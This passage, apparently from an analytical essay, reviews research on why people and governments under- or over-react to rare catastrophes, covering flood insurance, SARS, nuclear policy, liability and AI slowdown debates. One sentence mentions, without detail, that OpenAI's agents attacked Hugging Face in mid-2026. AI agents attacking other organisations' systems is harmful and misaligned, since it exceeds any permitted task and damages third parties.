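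Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments eventually choose the right amount of safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that this may never happen if people permanently set an AI system's values before they recognise the risk. After that, greater wealth would no longer help.

Their result is about speeding up all technology equally, so it doesn't rule out slowing AI while speeding up vaccines or computer security. In a 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against briefly delaying one technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of speeding up safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable if transformative AI is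 near.

### The case against waiting

One objection to delay is that people would die whom advanced AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, as in Jones's example, each year of delay would mean roughly 30 million more deaths. Even a 5% fall in deaths would save 3 million people a year. But 30 million is about 0.4% of the people alive, so a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. The objection is much stronger against delays meant to prevent smaller disasters, or delays that nobody uses to reduce the risk.

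Caution can also unintentionally discourage useful work. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended (Gans 2024). In another paper, he finds that making companies pay after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is persuasive for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford, but much less so for a disaster whose damages would be many times what the company could pay.

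Another objection is that alarming risks usually look smaller when people understand them better. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives the example of overpopulation, which serious people in the 1960s and 1970s feared would soon threaten human survival. If someone thinks a new danger has a 10% chance of being a major threat, she should expect a 90% chance that learning the truth would end her worry. Researchers can study some dangers well enough to dismiss them, while others stay frightening because the evidence remains poor. AI could rank high on lists of the worst risks partly for this reason.

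This doesn't justify ignoring the danger now. The original 10% already accounts for the likely good news, because a 90% chance of no threat and a 10% chance of a major one average out to 10%. The post therefore concludes that people can rationally worry more about AI than about risks they understand better, even if they will probably look over-worried afterwards. The starting figure is easier to dispute. One reader replied that if 99% of such fears shrink to a 1% risk and the rest prove certain, the right starting figure is only about 2%. Another thought that a technology more powerful than humans could justify starting at 50%. When estimates differ this much, research that narrows the range is valuable, as are precautions that governments can easily reverse.

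Some people who favour limits on AI now doubt the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Acemoglu, whose model recommends slow adoption, signed it, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that with hindsight the letter "seems premature", because stronger models had done no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned is the better argument, since the lack of harm was weak evidence even before the attack: three years without significant harm can't rule out a yearly risk of 63%.

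## Do people underestimate risks they have not experienced?

Psychologists and economists have found that some people worry far too little about rare dangers and others far too much. Almost all of this research concerns dangers that scientists can quantify, such as floods and car crashes, because otherwise nobody could say who had misjudged them. It therefore can't show whether people underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it can help explain why people take a danger more or less seriously than the evidence warrants, and how much personal experience matters.

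### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In one experiment in their 1973 paper *Availability*, they played people recorded lists of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names had appeared more often. Other listeners recalled more of the famous names than the less famous ones, which probably explains the mistake.

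The availability heuristic often works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. It fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, Americans thought that accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes and underestimated deaths from diabetes, which make the news much less often.

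Availability can therefore lead people to dismiss a danger they have never seen or to exaggerate one they watched on television last week.

### Rare events and small samples

People can also underestimate a danger because they haven't lived long enough to see it. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Someone who judged the risk only by what she had seen would then put it at zero. About 22% of people would see exactly one disaster and put the risk at 1 in 30, more than three times the true figure. The other 4% would see two or more and overestimate it further.

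The average of these estimates is exactly 1%, although three-quarters of them are too low. If disasters strike different places at different times, people can correct their mistakes by sharing their experiences. That is much harder when a disaster strikes everyone at once, as a severe pandemic does, because a whole generation may never have seen one.

### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

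In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether the way people learn about a rare event affects their choices. They gave 100 students in Israel pairs of gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed a random outcome from that gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

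Each pair had one option that was slightly better on average. The table shows how many students chose it.

| Better option on average | Alternative | Chosen after reading the odds | Chosen after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
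| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rarest outcome mattered less than it did to the students who read the odds, although the difference in the second row could be chance. Researchers call this pattern the description-experience gap. The third row most resembles a decision about preventing a disaster, because students chose between a small certain loss and the risk of a large one. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

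Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total, so many of them rarely or never saw the unlikely outcome. In the third row, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its probability would predict, and all 12 took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13. The outcomes from the second half of a student's presses predicted the final choice better than those from the first half, which suggests that people gave more weight to what they had seen recently.

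The largest possible loss was only 64 cents. A more basic objection is that these students may have reasoned sensibly from unrepresentative samples rather than neglected the rare event. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) traces this objection to a 2006 paper by Fox and Hadar. If unrepresentative samples were the whole explanation, showing people more evidence would fix the problem.

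### When does the gap shrink?

The best answer comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, the choices of people who sampled outcomes and people who read the odds differed by about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure.

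The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. In those choices, it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost vanished on one measure and was much smaller on the other. It also shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems. Paying people according to their choices made no clear difference.

Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But some gap remained even when the sample nearly matched the true odds, in five of the six problems with enough such trials to check. The evidence that people overweight recent draws is weaker. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

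Paying to prevent a disaster is usually a choice between a certain cost and a risky option, the kind of choice where the gap is largest. But officials who believe that slowing AI could hand the lead to China think both of their options are risky, so the experiments give less reason to expect them to neglect the rare disaster.

Frontier AI also differs from these gambles because no one has experienced the catastrophic outcome. People know of it only through descriptions, which tend to make them give rare events too much weight, but they have also used AI themselves without serious harm. In one experiment that combined description and experience, people read that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds of choosing and seeing the results, they preferred the gamble. A warning about AI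 might lose its effect in a similar way among people who use it every day.

### Flood insurance before and after floods

Homeowners in the United States face much larger stakes. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so they must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The government sets the price, which doesn't rise after a flood, and publishes maps that show each property's flood risk.

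Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in communities across the United States from 1980 to 2007. The number of policies per person rose by about 9% by the year after a large flood, then fell steadily, and after nine years was no longer clearly different from its level before the flood. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again. People bought about as much insurance after floods that did less damage as after those that did more, so they don't seem to have been learning how much damage a flood could do.

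The 9% rise is in the number of policies, not the share of homes insured. A town with 1,000 policies when it flooded would have about 1,090 a year later, so only a small minority of its uninsured residents would have bought insurance after the flood.

Gallagher simulated how people would buy flood insurance if they used the full 50-year record of floods, and the results didn't match actual purchases. People behaved more as if they gave recent floods extra weight and forgot old ones. New residents who had never heard about earlier floods could produce the same pattern, but the evidence is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with more people moving in didn't show a larger rise after a flood. The data count policies in each community without tracking individual owners, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from forgetting.

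People also responded to floods elsewhere. In communities that stayed dry but received the same local television news as a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded community. The rise was the same whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding, which suggests that viewers didn't consider how relevant the news was to their own risk. News of a disaster elsewhere can evidently make people prepare, but not necessarily the people who most need to.

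In an article about this research, Gallagher (2014) compares floods with a cluster of cancer cases, where people's reactions fitted the evidence better. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas the floods were spread over decades. People may be able to add up several recent events but lose track of older ones, even when maps summarise the risk for them.

It is hard to say whether homeowners buy too little insurance before a flood or too much afterwards. Most researchers think too few people have it, but it usually costs 30 to 40% more than the expected damage, so some homeowners could reasonably refuse. The rise and fall in coverage is better evidence of a mistake than the level of coverage, because the danger barely changed.

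### Countries that remembered SARS

In 2003 the coronavirus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China and killed 774 people. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) asked in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* whether places that SARS had reached took the related COVID-19 virus more seriously.

Between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most of the 178 countries and territories studied had no COVID-19 cases, people searched Google for "coronavirus" more in places that had recorded SARS cases. Those places scored about 11 points higher on an index of these searches, on which the average score was 9. People there also searched more for "SARS", especially in places where people had died of it.

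Ru and colleagues then looked at when 142 governments closed schools and workplaces, cancelled events or restricted gatherings and travel. Governments everywhere were more likely to act as cases rose, but those in places with SARS deaths reacted more strongly. Their estimates imply that a doubling of cases made a government about 1.5 times as likely to close all schools on a given day in a country without SARS deaths, and about 2.5 times as likely in a country with them. For closing workplaces, the figures are about 1.3 and 2.5. These estimates measure how strongly governments reacted to case numbers, which isn't quite the same as how early they acted.

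Proximity to China could explain the pattern instead, since nearby places had more reason to worry whatever they remembered. The study therefore excluded mainland China and controlled for each country's wealth, population and trade with China. It found the same pattern outside Asia, but only Canada, France and South Africa had any SARS deaths there, and France and South Africa had one each, so that check depends heavily on a few countries. Trade is also an imperfect measure of travel. SARS spread between countries mostly through air travel, and a country with many flights from the region in 2003 probably still had them in 2020.

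The effect may also have come from institutions rather than memories. After SARS, Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics, which could have helped even if every official had forgotten 2003. South Korea had no SARS deaths but also reacted quickly to COVID-19, probably because another coronavirus, MERS, had killed 38 people there in 2015 and the government then changed its laws. The South Korean case makes SARS a less precise measure of experience, but it supports the broader idea that governments prepare better for a danger they have faced before.

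One study found that countries with SARS deaths also had fewer COVID-19 cases per person up to May 2020. This is weak evidence that quick action saved lives, because the study only compared averages and the countries differed in many other ways.

### Worry, optimism and near misses

People may accept that a distant, gradual danger is serious and still not feel worried enough to act. In a 2006 article on climate change, Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind the Israeli experiment, argued that worry moves people to act more than statistics do, and that personal experience is a powerful source of worry. She also suggested that people can only worry about so much at once, and that they often take one protective step and then relax. Her explanation is plausible, but the article reviews earlier research and does not report a new test.

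Optimism about oneself is a different problem. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them. The bias varied between events, partly with how much experience the students had of them and how much control they thought they had over them.

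Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that some of this apparent bias could come from how averages work. Suppose 10 people out of 100 have a 50% chance of some illness and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is 5.9%, so 90 people can correctly say their risk is below average. The objection casts doubt on the usual evidence for optimism bias, but it doesn't show that people are never too optimistic.

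Human extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can sensibly think that they are less likely than other people to die in it. This kind of optimism could still affect AI developers, who may each believe that they are more careful than their rivals, even though this can't be true of all of them.

Near misses can also make people more confident. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people judged a manager whose project had succeeded by luck much more like a successful manager than a failed one. In a simulation of a Mars rover, people who knew that earlier drives through bad weather had ended safely were more willing to drive through it than people who did not, even though both groups had the same information about the chance of damage.

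The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how people can underestimate a risk they have not experienced. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to see these strikes as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, damage from a foam strike destroyed the shuttle during its return and killed all seven astronauts.

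A safe outcome justifies slightly less worry, but a short record of safe outcomes, like a short run of quiet years, is weak evidence. For example, after ten harmless strikes, the chance of disaster on each one could still be 26%.

In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the description of a near miss changed its effect. People who heard that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged were less inclined to buy insurance. Those who also heard that a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car were no longer reassured by the near miss. An AI incident that does no lasting harm could therefore lead people to prepare less if reports emphasise that the safeguards held, or more if they emphasise that the damage could easily have been worse.

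### How people think about extinction

People who agree on the chance of extinction may still disagree about how bad it would be. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked which step was worse, going from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to extinction. Fewer than a quarter chose the step to extinction. Most people seem to have thought mainly about the deaths, and the first step causes four times as many.

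When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, about half chose the step to extinction. About three-quarters did when they also read that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. So people don't usually reject the idea that extinction would be uniquely bad, but many don't think of the lost future unless somebody mentions it. This result is about people's values and doesn't show that they underestimate the probability of extinction.

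Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people would divide money among several threats. Humanity must survive all of them, so if the threats are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 50% and 90%, and a budget could raise either figure by 5 points. Spending it on the first threat would raise the overall chance of survival from 45% to 49.5%, while spending it on the second would raise it to 47.5%.

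| How the money is spent | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| All on the 90% threat | 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% |
| Half on each | 0.525 × 0.925 ≈ 48.6% |
| All on the 50% threat | 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5% |

The same 5-point reduction does more good against the threat that humanity is less likely to survive. Reducing that threat makes little difference if humanity then dies from the other one, but in this example the other threat is less likely to kill everyone.

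Elga and colleagues gave 2,072 people problems like this with three threats and $100 million to spend. People rightly spent more where money had a greater effect, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the threats with the lowest chance of survival. Rephrasing the problem made no clear difference, nor did calculating for people how much the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each threat.

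This mistake matters much less when the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two threats were 95% and 99%, and the money could add one percentage point to either, the best choice would raise the overall chance of survival by only 0.04 percentage points more than the worst. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, many far lower than most people expect for real threats. It shows that people find these calculations unintuitive, but not that they spend too little on preventing extinction overall.

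### When people overreact

Other research finds that people fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two factors explained much of the variation in the ratings. The first was dread, which was higher for hazards people saw as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which was higher for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely related than unfamiliarity to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

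In surveys, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts mostly ranked hazards by expected deaths, whereas the other groups also cared about how bad the worst accident could be, so the difference isn't simply a mistake by the public. The surveys contradict the idea that people always ignore a danger until they experience it.

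Fear can also push people towards a greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that about 350 more people than usual died on American roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number killed aboard the four hijacked planes. He attributed this to the switch from flying to driving. But Jenny Su and colleagues found in 2009 that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains but didn't drive more, so this kind of fear doesn't always lead people to a more dangerous form of travel.

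Germany's exit from nuclear power is a larger example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government quickly closed 8 of the country's 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the largest part of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

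Fukushima was one of several reasons Germany closed its nuclear plants. A 2002 law had already required a phase-out, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, months before the accident. Many Germans also objected to nuclear waste. Still, the government changed its mind within days of an earthquake and tsunami in Japan that revealed little about German reactors. The deaths from coal were more certain but much harder to notice, because nobody can identify a particular person whom the closures killed.

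Fear can also grow as people copy each other. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Some people believe that a danger is serious because others seem to, and some hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Each time someone repeats the claim, the danger becomes easier to recall, which persuades more people. Activists, companies and politicians can start the process deliberately.

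One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. After a television report in 1989 linked it to cancer in children, parents and schools stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer soon withdrew it from use on food. Official estimates of the risk were much lower than the report's, but the US government did consider Alar a probable cause of cancer. A cascade can therefore exaggerate a danger that is partly real. The same process could spread false reassurance if people stay calm because everyone around them does.

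### What predicts which mistake?

A recent, vivid example is probably the best predictor of overreaction. People do not have to experience it themselves. Germans reacted to an accident in Japan, and American homeowners reacted to floods reported on the local news. People are more likely to underreact when years have passed since the last disaster, or when they have taken the same risk many times without harm.

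How people respond to a risk also depends on what they have to do about it. In Slovic's surveys, people could ask for strict regulation without paying anything, while in the flood study they had to spend their own money every year on something that would probably be of no use to them. This may be why people can seem alarmed in surveys but complacent in their own decisions. Drivers and smokers also get something they want from driving and smoking and feel that they control the risk, which makes it less frightening.

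Frontier AI has features from both lists. It is new, hard to understand and, according to some experts, able to kill everyone, which should make it one of the most dreaded technologies. But hundreds of millions of people also use it regularly, find it helpful and have never seen it do serious harm. Before any catastrophe, this daily experience and the immediate drawbacks of acting seem likely to outweigh the dread, so people are more likely to underreact than overreact. This judgement is based on other kinds of risk, and people's reactions could change quickly after a dramatic accident.

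### How people respond to warnings about AI

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

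In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, so people don't simply ignore warnings about something that has never happened. The headlines didn't make them less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and can't show whether the concern lasted or led to action.

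In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several message themes on 1,063 people to find which would lead people to act. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Their surveys in five countries also suggest that people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment.

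One proposed explanation for why people might underestimate risks they have not experienced is that they avoid thinking about their own death. However, a large replication published in 2022 did not find the best-known experimental effect of the theory behind this explanation. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every seven months grows 32-fold in 35 months, but a person who expected the first increase to repeat each time would predict only sixfold growth. This error could make a forecast of rapid AI progress seem absurd.

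Trippenbach and colleagues' third explanation is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Films have shown audiences what a hostile AI might look like, but may also have made the idea seem like fiction. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample, because it affected public opinion even though it depicted a nuclear war that had never happened. They reply that people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because one can find some related experience behind almost any successful warning.

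They also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the 2023 letter calling for a pause and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. That fits the research on availability, though a rise in searches doesn't show that people wanted limits on frontier development.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they recommend using concerns about jobs, relationships and mental health to build support for regulating AI. This might well get more people involved, but voters who are worried about chatbots' effects on children may be satisfied with age limits and parental controls, which would do little to slow the development of the most capable systems or make them easier to control.

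## Why do governments under-prepare even when warned?

Governments can prepare too little for a danger even when most people judge it correctly. Politicians need votes, companies fight rules that cost them money, and courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm. This can make it easier to pay for a disaster afterwards than to prevent it.

### Do voters reward prevention?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied how federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness affected votes in US counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief goes to people and local governments after a disaster, while preparedness spending pays for measures such as flood barriers and emergency planning. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million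 on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no clear effect on votes. They controlled for each county's past voting, but presidents also sent more relief to counties that supported them, so some of the apparent reward could reflect support that was already growing.

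To estimate what preparedness was worth, they checked whether counties that received more of it later suffered less damage. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so

savings: 0.00105 × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million

cost: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

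Each dollar spent therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. A flood barrier lasts longer than that, so the estimate also includes savings from later cycles. After allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the total is about $15 per dollar.

The total is quite uncertain, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects. PreventionWeb's *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019) reports savings of $6 for each dollar of federal grants. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) cites some much worse results, including a $261 million system of sand dunes that saved the government only $46 million after Hurricane Sandy. The federal programmes as a whole still seem to have been worth more than they cost.

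Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might not reward preparedness. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than others, so confusion about which president deserved credit probably isn't the explanation. Larger projects didn't earn votes either. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared benefits such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness spending goes to shared benefits.

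*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do want disaster prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The survey also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. The pandemic might have influenced these answers, but people still strongly preferred prevention in a second survey in 2023.

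Actual votes provide some evidence that voters support disaster prevention. Gilens and colleagues found that voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them. But there were only 11 prevention measures, so one more defeat would have brought their approval rate slightly below 75%. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster.

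Other surveys also find little sign of a preference for relief. In an experiment reported in *Prevention or relief* (2026), participants supported relief no more than prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave preparedness $48 million. People who had lived through a disaster didn't give noticeably more to preparedness. In separate experiments, telling people what a project would cost and how much damage it would prevent changed their support.

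Voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done, but few voters ever hear about a drainage project that works. Legislators may not tell voters, because legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Healy and Malhotra mention a possible exception from the late 1990s, when the federal government gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for local preparedness, in a programme that openly involved businesses and residents. In the next election, the president's party did about 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. The government didn't choose the communities at random, so this is only a hint that politicians could get credit for prevention if people noticed it.

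### Who pays and who benefits?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups often organise better than large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it. A citizen has only $50 at stake, her effort would almost certainly change nothing, and she would benefit from the rule even if others did all the work.

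Political support for prevention is hard to build because nobody knows who would have been hurt. The people a safer chemical plant would save can't form a campaign group, and some may not have been born.

Rules like the US Clean Air Act, which impose costs on a few companies and benefit everyone, do sometimes pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in 1980 that somebody has to mobilise the public first, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. This usually takes a scandal or a disaster, as well as a talented campaigner. Wilson's account explains why such rules tend to come late, and why companies can often weaken them afterwards, when the public has stopped paying attention but the industry's lawyers still attend the regulator's meetings.

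### Harms too large for a company to pay

Liability could avoid some of these problems, since it doesn't need a majority in the legislature each time. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than that.

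Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and no insurance, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Each year, the precaution would save society an expected 0.5% of the damage an accident would cause, but it would save the developer at most 0.5% of its assets, or $100 million.

| Damage from the accident | Worth of the precaution to society | Most the developer would pay for it |
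|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $100 million |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $100 million |

If the precaution costs $1 billion, society should want it in the last two rows, but the developer would never buy it. Once the damage exceeds $20 billion, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make the developer any more careful. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in cases like these, where the company would go bankrupt or nobody would be left to sue it. Liability can bankrupt companies in ordinary industries too. The Californian electricity company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, when it faced around $30 billion in wildfire claims.

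Governments could make companies buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers have limited funds. American nuclear operators have about $16 billion of cover for an accident, while Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $150 billion.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for small AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose 20 such accidents happen for every $100 billion disaster. The developer in the example could pay only $20 billion for the disaster, so courts would have to add $4 billion to the damages for each small accident to make up the missing $80 billion. For a $500 billion disaster, they would have to add $24 billion per accident, which is more than the developer owns. The proposal could make companies more careful about large disasters, but the extra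 damages can't make up the full shortfall for the largest ones.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes cause a different problem from the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. Fishermen who overfish can see their catches shrink, and they have often learned to agree on limits. People can't learn about rare catastrophes this way, because they may not see one until it is too late.

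Wiener, a law professor, gives several reasons why societies neglect these risks. People have no examples to remember, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. They also become numb to large death tolls, so a disaster that would kill a million people doesn't worry them a thousand times as much as one that would kill a thousand. The law also deters companies too little, for reasons like those in the liability example. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the opposite of what Slovic's surveys found for nuclear power.

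Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty, which supporters often cite. A government can allow a food additive that might cause rashes and ban it later if it does, but it can't take that approach to a disaster it might not survive. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, a concern that opponents of an AI slowdown have about China.

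Asteroids are a partial counterexample, since they show that governments can act on a danger they have never experienced, at least when it costs little and nobody organises against it. No one alive has seen an asteroid devastate a country, but in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it had done so by about 2011. The search was cheap and no industry stood to lose from it. Even so, NASA missed its next target. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

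### Collingridge's dilemma and leaded petrol

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good test, because governments acted on it very late. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and in 1925 several public health researchers warned that exhaust fumes could poison the wider public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

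The US government began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then it was clear that changing an established technology could be well worth the trouble. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of a deep cut in lead would be roughly ten times the costs, and average blood lead levels in Americans have since fallen by more than 90%. Carmakers also had a reason to support the change, because lead ruined catalytic converters.

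The case only partly fits the dilemma. Researchers foresaw the danger in 1925, although they couldn't prove it, and the government later changed the technology. The main harm from waiting was half a century of lead poisoning. Changing a technology late would be harder if people couldn't withdraw it, as with an AI model that has already been widely copied.

Collingridge wanted governments to favour technologies that are easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available in case their first choice turned out to be wrong. He didn't conclude that they should ban anything they were unsure about.

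### Warnings before COVID-19

Governments had plenty of warning about a pandemic. Britain's national risk register had long listed pandemic influenza among the most serious dangers. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a simulated respiratory virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed confusion about who was in charge and shortages of equipment. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

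Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had focused its planning too narrowly on influenza and had thought too little about how to stop a virus from spreading. This was partly a failure of judgement rather than of incentives, and spending more on the same plans would not have fixed it.

American spending on health emergencies rose after each scare and then fell. Congress provided about $6 billion for bird flu in 2005 and 2006, more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. These were mostly one-off payments. The main federal grants for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of about half after inflation. The government gave out 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile in 2009 and never fully replaced them. At the start of 2020, the stockpile held about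 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic might require.

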